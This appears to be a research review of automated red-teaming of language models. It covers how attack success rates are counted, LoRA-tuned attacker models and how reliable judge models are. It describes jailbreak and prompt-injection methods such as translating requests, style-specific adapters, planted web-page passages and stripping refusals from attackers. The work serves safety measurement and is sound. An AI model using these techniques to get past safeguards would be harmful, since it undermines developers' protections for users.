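# Automated red-teaming with LoRA-tuned attacker models: judge reliability, seed prompts and attack diversity over repeated rounds

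## How an automated red-teaming pipeline produces a success rate

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points before an adversary does. For a large language model, this involves writing inputs that may lead the model to do what its developer has tried to prevent, such as explaining how to commit a crime or revealing private data. People used to write nearly all such inputs by hand. In automated red-teaming, one language model writes them, the model under test responds, and a third model labels each response safe or unsafe. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that end in an unsafe response. Researchers use it to rank attacks, and developers cite it as evidence that a new model is harder to break than the last.

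Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two common kinds of attack. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a harmful request that uses some tactic to get past a model's safety measures. A prompt injection gets the model to follow instructions from a source it should not obey, often a few sentences planted in a web page or email that the model reads for a user.

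### From seed prompt to label

The pipeline starts from a seed prompt, which states a request or a goal. The attacker model turns the seed into an attack, the target model responds, and the judge model labels the response.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives "persuade the user to do daily exercise" as one example of an attacker's goal. Suppose the target is an assistant whose user has asked for a summary of a web page. The attacker reads the goal and writes a passage to insert into the page. The target then summarizes the page, including the passage, and the judge receives the summary with a yes/no question asking whether it urges daily exercise. The attempt counts as a success if the answer is yes, for example because the summary ends by telling the user to go for a run every morning.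 It fails if the summary keeps to the subject of the page. The advice is harmless, but the test is whether an outsider can make the target give advice the user did not ask for.

The attacker turns a seed $q$ into an attack $p$, the target turns $p$ into a response $y$, and the judge returns $J(q,y)$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In Beutel and colleagues' design, the judge is a language model whose output is the probability it assigns to "yes", so counting successes requires a cut-off. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 for both of its score-based judges. Pipelines also differ in what the judge receives. In the exercise case it receives only the question and the response, whereas Zymet and colleagues also include the attack.

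Many pipelines use the judge's label to guide the search for further attacks. Zymet and colleagues build each instruction to the attacker from about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. In every trial, a small neural network scores 500 random combinations and passes the highest-scoring one to the attacker. The attacker writes a prompt, the target responds, and the judge labels the result. That label then trains the network for the next trial. A wrong label therefore distorts the final count and steers later attacks towards combinations like the one that received it.

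Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used this loop in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They had a language model generate half a million questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a smaller classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. They warned that flawed classifiers raise false alarms and miss real failures, and advised having people or other classifiers check the flagged replies when false alarms are common.

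Developers have since moved the method from testing into training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained for internal use and whose attacks were used to train GPT-5.6. Searching for weaknesses now takes a lot of compute by itself. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automatic search for jailbreaks that work across many requests.

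### Turns, attempts and training rounds

The word "round" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature, because it can stand for three different things.

A turn is one attacker message and one target reply within a conversation. An attempt is one complete try at a seed prompt, whether the attacker starts afresh or revises an earlier try. A training round is one cycle in which developers update the attacker, the target or both using the results so far. "Round" can refer to any of the three, and in everyday speech a round of conversation is a turn. When Nguyen and colleagues allow an attack "up to five rounds of rephrasing", they mean attempts, because each new wording goes to the target and draws a new response, and no model's weights change. When MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that the attacker improved "over many rounds of play", it means training rounds, so the attacker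 at the end is a different model from the one at the start.

A training round with 100 seed prompts, five attempts per seed and four turns per attempt produces 500 attempts and 2,000 target replies. The number of labels depends on which replies the judge scores. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks, treats the whole conversation as one attempt and has the judge read only the last reply, so that these attacks can be compared fairly with single-message ones. A variant in the same paper also uses the verdicts on earlier replies, which gives each conversation more chances to count as a success.

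Attempts can also be hard for readers to count. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested runs five separate searches of up to five revisions each, so the target may produce up to 25 responses to a single seed. Only the five final revisions go forward to selection, so a reader told only that the attack had "five candidates" would have little idea how often it queried the target.

### Success per attempt and success per seed

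Once the labels exist, there are two obvious ways to add them up. Suppose a run has four seed prompts and five attempts at each, with these results (1 marks a success):

| Seed prompt | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

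Six of the 20 attempts succeeded, so the success rate per attempt is 30%. Two of the four seeds gave way at least once, so the success rate per seed is 50%. With $n$ seeds, $K_i$ attempts at seed $i$, and $y_{it}$ for the response to attempt $t$ at that seed, the definitions are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{K_i}J(q_i,y_{it})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_i},\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{seed}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t\le K_i}J(q_i,y_{it}).$$

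The maximum in the per-seed formula equals 1 if any attempt at the seed succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues give an equivalent formula and note that it gives "a fraction of goals, not of individual responses".

Both figures are correct. The 30% is the share of attempts in this run that succeeded, but it doesn't show that seed A produced five of the six successes. The 50% is the share of goals that the attacker reached within five tries, and it counts seed B, with one success, the same as seed A, with five. More attempts at the same seeds can raise the per-seed rate but never lower it, while the per-attempt rate can rise or fall.

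Other rules give different rates from the same table. By default, *SEMA-Auto* reports a rate based on one attempt per seed. Here that would be 25%, since only seed A succeeds on the first attempt, although if the attempts came in random order the average would be 30%, the same as the per-attempt rate. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes a much stricter standard, under which a jailbreak prompt counts only if all $k$ repeated evaluations return an unsafe verdict. Only seed A would pass a rule of this kind, which again gives 25%.

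Many attackers move on to the next seed after a first success. In the table, they would make one attempt on A, three on B and five each on C and D, for two successes in 14 attempts. The per-seed rate would stay at 50%, but the per-attempt rate would drop from 30% to 14% with the same attacker, target and judge. A per-attempt rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the rule for when the attacker stops.

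Published work uses one name for both rates, sometimes within a single paper. Against Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, Zymet and colleagues report a success rate of 45.0% in one experiment and 93.4% in another. The first figure is a share of 10,000 attempts, while the second is a share of the 400 goals in HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, with up to 150 attempts at each goal. The two experiments also used different judges and seeds, so the counting method does not explain the whole gap. Wallace and colleagues likewise define the success rate as the percentage of test cases with at least one successful attack in one chart, and as the average across attempts in another.

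### What a success rate estimates

Careful labelling would explain the difference between 30% and 50%, but we still wouldn't know whether two rates with the same label show that one model is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Microsoft Research, addresses this problem with tools from statistics and from measurement theory in the social sciences.

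Chouldechova and colleagues argue that studies of attack success regularly compare rates that measure different kinds of quantity. They use the example of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard one. The comparison is indisputable as a description of these patients. The claim that the new treatment is better also covers patients outside the trial, and it holds only if both percentages estimate the same kind of quantity. If the researchers had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old, adding more patients would not have made the comparison valid.

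In their framework a reported success rate is an estimate, and what it estimates (the estimand, in statistical language) is a probability that the researchers have to define before they measure anything. Three components fix it. A success criterion $s$ states which responses really count as undesirable, as an expert adjudicator with the full policy in hand would decide. A goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes the population of harmful requests that the study is about. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover what the attacker knows, what it may change and what resources it has. A rule of aggregation then turns verdicts on single responses into a verdict on a goal. If $L(P)$ is the target's response to a request $P$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the estimand for a single attempt is

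$$\alpha_1=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s(L(P);P)=1\big],$$

and for the best of $K$ attempts it is

$$\alpha_K=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{k\le K}s(L(P)_k;P)=1\Big].$$

These are different quantities, as two-year and three-year survival are.

The paper considers a comparison of two rates sound if their estimands are comparable, which it calls conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand. Without conceptual coherence, better measurement cannot make the comparison sound. Precise measurement also cannot make up for a poor criterion. A study could define an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate of such responses without error, but the result would have no bearing on safety.

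The framework requires a written success criterion, because nobody can say how accurate a judge is without one, but Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreak studies seldom provide it. The framework also doesn't specify how similar two sets of conditions must be for their rates to be comparable, so that remains a matter of judgement. It applies only when someone wants to compare rates. A red team that wants to show that a failure is possible needs only one genuine example.

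The judge stands in for $s$. In the exercise case, the criterion is that the target pushed exercise on a user because a planted passage told it to, but the judge checks only whether the text urges exercise. If the page was already about jogging, a faithful summary might well get a "yes", and the pipeline would record a false success. Real cases can be far more extreme. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, on 50 requests and three targets. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while a language model with written scoring instructions counted four (2.7%). They read one target's 50 final responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. They point out that disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong, since two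 judges may apply different criteria or apply the same one with different errors.

Seed prompts stand in for $\mathcal{D}$. A list of 50 or 400 requests is a sample from some population of harmful goals, but that population is usually unspecified. If the list includes requests that a model could answer without breaking any policy, they will raise the success rate without showing that the model is unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues found such requests in a published benchmark.

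Letting the attacker hold a conversation is a condition of the attack, while counting success at any turn and setting the number of tries per seed are part of the aggregation. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison that gave one attack 392 responses per seed in which to succeed and the other a single response.

Each training round changes the attack method, so an attacker tested after three rounds is a different model from the one tested after one, even if the seeds, judge and number of attempts stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers build an attack method using a particular target, set of prompts and judge, any of which may differ from those used to measure the reported rate. It matters whether the same seeds were used to build the attacks and to measure them. In their HarmBench experiment, Zymet and colleagues trained their selecting network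 on one set of requests with one judge, then stopped training and measured success on other requests with another judge. If the target trains alongside the attacker, the system under test changes too. A success rate that falls from one round to the next may then reflect a sturdier target, a weaker attacker or both, and separating these effects requires running the attacker from one round against the target from another.

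## Attacker models fine-tuned with LoRA

A success rate may fall from one round to the next because of the attacker model, most simply because it refuses to write attacks. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write a jailbreak usually looks like one. Researchers therefore fine-tune their attackers, training an existing model further on the task of attacking. They often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

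### Refusals by the attacker

In preliminary tests reported in *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of the time when asked to write attacks. Another version of *ADVERSA*, by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, gives the same figure for off-the-shelf models in general, which is more than a test of GPT-4 can support. But the problem extends beyond GPT-4. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes a system for long multi-turn attacks, reports that most of the instruction-tuned models its developers tried either refused outright or produced correctly formatted output with no real attack in it.

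Suppose an attacker refuses a share $\rho$ of its attempts, and the attacks it does write succeed at a rate $a$. If the refused attempts stay in the denominator, the reported success rate per attempt is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{reported}}=(1-\rho)\,a.$$

The reported success rate counts each attempt the attacker refuses as resistance by the target, although the target never faced an attack. If the attacker refuses $\rho=85\%$ of attempts and succeeds in $a=40\%$ of the rest, the reported rate is 6%. With five independent attempts per seed, the per-seed rate is about 27%, compared with 92% for an equally skilled attacker that never refuses.

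Excluding refused attempts brings the rate per attempt back to 40%, but only for the goals the attacker pursued. If the attacker refuses the most harmful goals, and the target resists those best, the corrected figure will be too high. Readers need the number of refusals as well as the rate, preferably broken down by goal.

An attacker's refusal can also go unnoticed. If the pipeline sends it to the target as an attack, the target gives a harmless answer and the judge correctly labels that answer safe. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) rejects messages that open with a stock refusal or are too short or too long. These invalid messages made up at most 2.9% of the attacks at any checkpoint after training began. A filter that checks only the opening would still miss a fluent message that contains no attack.

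Many early studies avoided refusals by choosing attackers with little safety training. This restricts the choice of attacker and makes it hard to study how an attacker's ability affects its success. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They first used LoRA to remove refusals from 22 models, because otherwise a capable attacker with strict safety training could have scored below a weaker one that refused less often. They then tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Success, averaged over targets, rose almost linearly with the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues had therefore already designed a study around attacker refusals, although Owiredu-Ashley presents them as a confound that earlier work had not systematically addressed.

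### How LoRA works

A language model consists largely of matrices of numbers called weights. A layer with weight matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into $Wx$. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of $W$, whereas LoRA freezes $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx .$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The researcher picks a small rank $r$, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the addition. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together form the adapter.

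The adapter has $r(d+k)$ numbers, compared with $dk$ in the full matrix. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, a size that occurs in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models, rank 32 gives

$$32\times(8{,}192+8{,}192)=524{,}288,$$

whereas $W$ itself has about 67.1 million entries. LoRA therefore trains 0.8% as many numbers for this matrix. The restriction is that $BA$ has rank 32 at most, so whatever the input, the change in the layer's output stays within the same 32 of 8,192 possible dimensions. Researchers usually add adapters to many layers, and the combined effect can be large. Panfilov and colleagues' results show that it is enough to turn a model that refuses to attack into one that attacks.

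Training also needs memory for each number it changes, because the optimizer keeps running records of past updates. LoRA reduces this memory but still has to hold the frozen weights. At 16 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes before training starts. QLoRA reduces this to about 35 gigabytes by storing the frozen weights at 4 bits each, and trains the adapter at higher precision. Owiredu-Ashley trained a 70-billion-parameter attacker this way in about ten hours on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

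If researchers keep the adapter separate, they can switch it off to restore the original model and compare the attacker before and after training without storing two copies. They can also use one base model with several adapters, each trained for a different kind of attack.

### Learning from examples and learning from a judge

LoRA determines which parameters training can change, but the attacker still needs a training signal. One option is supervised fine-tuning, in which the researcher collects example attacks and trains the model to imitate them. This training doesn't use a target model or a judge, so the attacker depends heavily on the quality and variety of its examples.

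The other is reinforcement learning, in which the attacker writes its own attacks and the judge's verdict is the reward. Tava's attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model with a rank-16 adapter, writes 16 attacks on each goal, and training compares each attack's reward with the average for its group. If four of the 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. An attack that the judge wrongly counts as a success gets the same weight as a real one. If all 16 receive the same verdict, the group provides no training signal.

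*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports three training runs of 24 updates each. The median attack success rate during training rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three, even though the target was also training. The attacks became less varied, and Tava links this form of mode collapse to a reward that counts only success.

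### ADVERSA: 15 conversations with three targets

Owiredu-Ashley trained an attacker to imitate single-turn examples based on three public benchmarks, tuning Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with QLoRA at rank 32. The targets were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker had five goals, such as getting the target to write a phishing email or a fake academic abstract. It held one conversation of up to 10 turns with each target for each goal, 15 in total.

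The same three models also served as judges. After each turn, all three scored the reply from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the attacker did not receive the scores. A conversation counted as a success once the median score reached 4 and at least two judges gave 4 or more. The second condition is redundant, because the median of three scores is at least 4 only when at least two of them are.

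The table combines the results with a count of the turn-by-turn scores that Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues published.

| Target | Successes in 5 conversations | Turn of success | Replies scored | Attacker refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 32 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 | 38 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 2 | 42 | 0 |
| All | 4 of 15 | mean 1.25 | 112 | 3 |

Four of the 15 conversations succeeded, a rate of 26.7%. The study is a pilot with one conversation per pair of goal and target, too few to rank the targets. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, runs from about 11% to 52% for the overall rate. It runs from 12% to 77% for Claude's two successes in five, and from 4% to 62% for one success in five. Even these intervals assume that the conversations are independent draws from a larger population, but the same five goals recur with every target.

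Three of the four successes came on the first turn and one on the second, after the attacker had recast a request that GPT-5.2 refused. None of the 85 or more later replies succeeded. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the opening may matter more than sustained pressure, but rightly limits the claim to this data set. An attacker trained only on single-turn examples should do best on the first turn. The five test goals also come from the same public benchmarks as the training examples, so the attacker may have been trained on some of them. An attacker trained on whole conversations might well succeed later.

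### What the judges agreed on

Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues report that, as judges, Claude and GPT-5.2 gave the same score to 59.8% of replies, Gemini and GPT-5.2 to 51.8%, and Claude and Gemini to 40.9%. They take these rates, which look poor, as evidence that judges are unreliable in adversarial settings.

The agreement rates of 41% to 60%, however, count only exact matches on a five-point scale. Most of the disagreement was between 1, a flat refusal, and 2, a refusal that acknowledges the topic. When two judges gave a reply 1 and the third gave it 2, only one of the three pairs of judges matched, although all three counted the attack as a failure. Every judge gave the four successful attacks a 4 or 5. Agreement on whether an attack succeeded must therefore have been higher, but neither version of the paper reports it.

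Agreement also cannot show that the panel was right, since there were no human labels to check it against. Owiredu-Ashley writes that the median prevented false positives and false negatives by single judges, but without human labels "false" can only mean "different from the median". Each model also judged its own replies. The average score was 1.87 for a model's own replies and 1.76 for another model's, a gap that the paper treats as too uncertain to interpret. The two versions also differ on whether the judges saw only the current reply or the whole conversation, which matters because a reply that looks harmless alone may look different after nine turns of context.

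### Three lost turns and a drifting attacker

All three refusals by the fine-tuned attacker came in conversations with Gemini, where it lost about 7% of its turns to them. The published scores cover 38 replies by Gemini, so the three refusals bring the total to 41 turns, which matches the paper's average of 8.2 turns over five conversations. Owiredu-Ashley writes that the attacker lost 3 of Gemini's "10 possible attack turns", but 10 is the limit for a single conversation, and the five together allowed 50.

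The correction weakens the argument that Gemini looked safer than Claude because it faced fewer attacks. Gemini faced 38 attacks, while Claude faced 32 because two of its conversations ended after one turn. In the four conversations where the attacker failed, Gemini faced 37 of a possible 40 attacks. The three lost turns might still have mattered, but the two targets' results differ by only one conversation, a gap that needs no special explanation.

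The attacker's refusals would matter more if they depended on the target. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the wording of Gemini's refusals may have triggered the attacker's remaining safety training. Nobody has tested this, and three refusals are too few to establish a pattern. If so, the same attacker is effectively weaker against some targets than others, and a comparison between targets would need a separate count of attacker refusals for each.

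Attacker drift is harder to detect. In earlier trials of 30 turns, the attacker began to abandon its goal and copy the target's friendly tone after about 15 turns. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights and had stopped attacking. Owiredu-Ashley attributes this to the attacker having trained only on single messages, while a long conversation fills up with the target's polite and helpful text, which pulls the attacker's writing in the same direction. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. One test would be to give the attacker transcripts of equal length in which the target is curt.

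For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to 10 turns and told the attacker not to mirror the target. Both changes came at once, so the results cannot show how much the instruction contributed.

A drifted turn counts as resistance by the target, as a refusal does, but it contains no stock phrase for a filter to catch. Drift also complicates another of the study's findings. In the nine unsuccessful conversations without a refusal, the median score averaged 2.04 over the first three turns and 1.30 over the last three. Owiredu-Ashley attributes the decline to targets recognising persistent attacks and hardening against them, but scores would also fall if the attacks got worse. Hardening may be likelier, since drift appeared well after turn 10 in the earlier trials, but outsiders cannot check because the attack prompts are unpublished. Counting the turns on which the attacker was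 still pursuing its goal would help to separate the two explanations.

### Red-Bandit: one adapter for each style

A single attacker may also fail because its one approach doesn't suit the target. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained ten rank-8 adapters on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model they chose partly for its light safety training. Each adapter specialises in one style of attack, such as role play, slang or historical scenarios. During testing, the system selects an adapter for each attempt based on how the target has responded so far.

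The selection works like a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown odds, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. One rule, $\varepsilon$-greedy, picks the style with the best record 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. Another, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives little-used styles a bonus. At step $t$ it picks the style $i$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

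where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the style's average reward so far and $n_i$ the number of times the system has used it. The bonus shrinks as a style accumulates trials.

During training, a version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, checks only the attack, and the adapter is rewarded if the attack itself looks unsafe. During testing, a smaller version classifies the target's reply instead. Training without a target saves time, but a prompt that looks unsafe may not produce an unsafe reply. In a separate experiment with a different attacker, Ziakas and colleagues compared rewarding the attacker for its prompts with rewarding it for the target's replies, using 200 HarmBench goals and up to 20 attempts per goal. The attacker rewarded for its prompts trained in 24 hours and succeeded on 56% of goals against Llama-3.1-8B and 82% against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The one rewarded for replies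 took 42 hours and reached 46% and 76%. Some test goals also appeared in the training data, but the overlap was the same for both attackers.

On AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, Red-Bandit with the UCB rule had a success rate against GPT-4o of 29.8% with one attempt per goal and 93.3% with ten. Both rates come from a judge that looks for refusal phrases. In Nguyen and colleagues' translation test, this kind of judge gave sharply different results from a language-model judge. Ziakas and colleagues chose it to match earlier studies, and decided against GPT-4o as a judge because it often labelled successful attacks safe. Their figures are therefore better suited to comparing attack methods than to estimating how often GPT-4o gave harmful help.

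An ablation against Llama-3.1-8B, with one attempt per goal, separated the effect of the adapters from that of the bandit that selects styles. The base model with random styles succeeded on 38.5% of goals. Adding only the bandit raised this to 50.9%, adding only the trained adapters raised it to 55.8%, and adding both raised it to 58.7%. The test set has 104 goals, so adding the bandit to the adapters gained three goals.

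Ziakas and colleagues propose diagnosing each target's weaknesses from the styles chosen to attack it, but their results give reason for doubt because the choice often depended on the selection rule. Against GPT-4o, the UCB rule used historical scenarios most often (23.7% of attempts) and slang in only 7.3% of attempts, whereas $\varepsilon$-greedy used slang in 45.8%. Against GPT-3.5-turbo, UCB again used historical scenarios most often, while $\varepsilon$-greedy used uncommon dialects in 71.3% of attempts. The two rules had the same most-used style only against Llama-3.1-8B. A greedy rule can keep choosing whichever style happens to succeed early. Trying every style equally often and comparing their success rates would give a better diagnosis.

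### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

LoRA limits how far each layer can change, which might make an attacker model less effective or its attacks less varied. The limit might also help by keeping the model close to its original fluency. There seems to be no controlled comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning for attacker models, on either attack success or diversity.

The closest experiment is in *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to draw toxic text from another GPT-2. The paper concludes that LoRA is necessary for effective training. In one test, removing a penalty for straying from the original model made little difference, while removing LoRA as well lowered the score considerably. But the alternative to LoRA was training only the last two blocks of the network, so the test compares two kinds of partial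 fine-tuning. The score also multiplies toxicity by diversity, so it is hard to tell which of them fell.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on a classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe. Over 15 training runs each, LoRA averaged 84.45% accuracy and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which the paper calls equivalent. An earlier test in the paper was inconclusive. The only training setting that changed between the two tests was the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and choosing it separately for each method raised LoRA's result by 1.88 points. Comparing attackers with one learning rate for both methods could therefore make LoRA look weak when the rate was just badly chosen. The classifier results also don't show whether attackers trained with the two methods would write equally varied attacks.

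The existing LoRA attackers cannot fill the gap, because they differ in too many ways at once:

| Attacker | Base model | Rank | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owiredu-Ashley | Llama-3.1-70B | 32 | Example attacks |
| Tava | Qwen2.5-14B | 16 | Judge's verdict on the target's reply |
| Ziakas and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 8 | Classifier's verdict on the attack itself |

They also faced different targets and judges. A controlled test would change only the fine-tuning method and repeat the training several times, since Tava's three runs with identical settings averaged success rates of 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2% during training.

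## What a judge model decides and how often it agrees with people

An attacker trained on a judge's verdicts learns to produce whatever the judge counts as a success. Some judges check only whether the target refused, while others check whether its response would help someone do harm. A judge can also misapply its criterion. A success rate therefore depends on the judge's criterion and on how often its verdicts match a person's.

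### Four questions about one response

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot must never give away the ending of a detective novel, and an attacker wants to know who committed the murder in one of them and how. In the book, the gardener poisoned the tea. A judge could check whether the chatbot refused, whether it tried to answer, whether its response contains forbidden content, or whether the attacker got what they wanted. These can have different answers:

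| Response | Refused? | Tried to answer? | Forbidden content? | Useful to the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss endings, then explains that the gardener poisoned the tea | In words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cheerfully agrees to reveal everything, then adds only that the murderer had a secret | No | In tone only | No | No |
| Names the gardener but not the method | No | In part | Yes | In part |
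| Gives away the ending of a different novel | No | No | Yes | No |

A judge that looks for refusal phrases would count every response as a success except the one that gives the full answer, while a judge that looks for forbidden content would count all but the empty one. Both would report a success rate of 75% but disagree about two of the four responses. A judge that requires a complete answer would report 25%.

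Usefulness is the hardest of these to assess, because the judge has to know the right answer. If the chatbot had confidently blamed the butler, only someone who knew the book would have seen that the response was worthless. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this problem by choosing test prompts that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. Human labellers can face the same difficulty. Those in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) were experienced red-teamers but had no specialist knowledge of the biology, chemistry and other fields that the attacks covered.

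Published judges apply quite different criteria. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) instructs its judge to label a response unsafe only if it contains harmful content that addresses the request in specific detail. JailbreakRadar, one of six judges compared in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), is more lenient. It accepts an expression of willingness in place of the requested information, as long as the response stays on topic and adds some substance of its own.

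Other designs combine the answers to more than one question. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) scores each response from 0 to 2 on both "legitimization" (how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable) and "enablement" (how far it helps someone carry the act out). In most hazard categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. This rule rightly counts a response that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it, but it also counts one that praises the crime without explaining anything, which would not help an attacker.

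*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a scheme used at Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming. Graders score the request before they read the response, so that a harmless answer doesn't make the request look innocent or a dangerous one make it look malicious. They rate the same working scanner for security flaws as a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but as critical if the user named a victim. They also score the conversation as a whole, because three partial answers may add up to a working tool.

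The judge also needs the original request. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, provide it without the rewritten attack, since rewriting may disguise the request so heavily that the judge could no longer determine whether the response fulfils it.

### Empty jailbreaks

Many early studies counted any response without an explicit refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues argued in 2024 that this had badly inflated success rates. They tried to reproduce a published attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic and had a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4, but the responses they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

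Their explanation was that attacks which get past a model's refusals also tend to make the model less capable. This is hard to test on an ordinary chat model, because a poor answer may reflect unwillingness or inability. They therefore ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model trained to answer harmful requests, so that differences in answer quality would reflect ability alone. They also used the attacks when asking GPT-4o 171 harmless multiple-choice questions. In both experiments, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers.

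This tendency has important exceptions. The most effective attacks in the study used one language model to rephrase requests for another, and many of the resulting answers were good. Choosing the best of the 37 attacks for each prompt gave average scores of at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three safety-trained targets. Empty jailbreaks explain why some published success rates were too high, but an attacker with enough methods to try could still break those targets easily.

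Later work has repeated the warning, but the practice continues. Nguyen and colleagues' translation test showed the same problem two years later. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on an automated attack, scored earlier attacks with the judges released alongside them. One of those judges still matches refusal keywords, and it was more permissive than the judges with written scoring rules.

### How judges reach a verdict

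A refusal-phrase matcher searches the response for expressions such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It takes very little compute and always gives the same result on the same text, but it can only judge whether the model refused.

A trained classifier is a model that researchers fine-tune on labelled responses. The HarmBench classifier, built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a response, and decides whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. Llama Guard instead checks a conversation against a list of unsafe content categories.

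The third option is to give a general chat model written instructions and ask it for a verdict. Researchers can change the criterion by editing the instructions, but the model's safety training may cause it to refuse. Chao and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B often refused to act as a judge, and that the 70-billion-parameter version needed a new prompt to work as one. Mu avoided the problem by using a model without the usual refusals.

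StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues' judge, comes in two versions. The first is a set of instructions for a general model. The second is a small classifier trained on about 15,000 responses that the first version had labelled, so it may have learned that version's mistakes too.

People rarely judge responses themselves because it is expensive. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 to have 1,361 responses labelled five times each, or about $1.84 per response. At that price, labelling the 10,000 attempts in one of Zymet and colleagues' experiments would cost about $18,000. The prompted judge could score a dozen attacks on all 313 StrongREJECT prompts for less than a dollar. According to *JailbreakEval* (2024), human labelling had fallen to third place among the methods in use by 2024.

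Judges also differ in the form of the verdict. Many give a yes or no, which forces a decision on partial answers. StrongREJECT gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the judge gives the response that names only the gardener a 3 for specificity and a 5 for convincingness, these become 0.5 and 1, and the score is 0.75. The score still depends on accurate ratings. An empty response would score 0.5 if the judge found it fully convincing, and the response that declines and then answers would score 0 if the judge marked it as a refusal.

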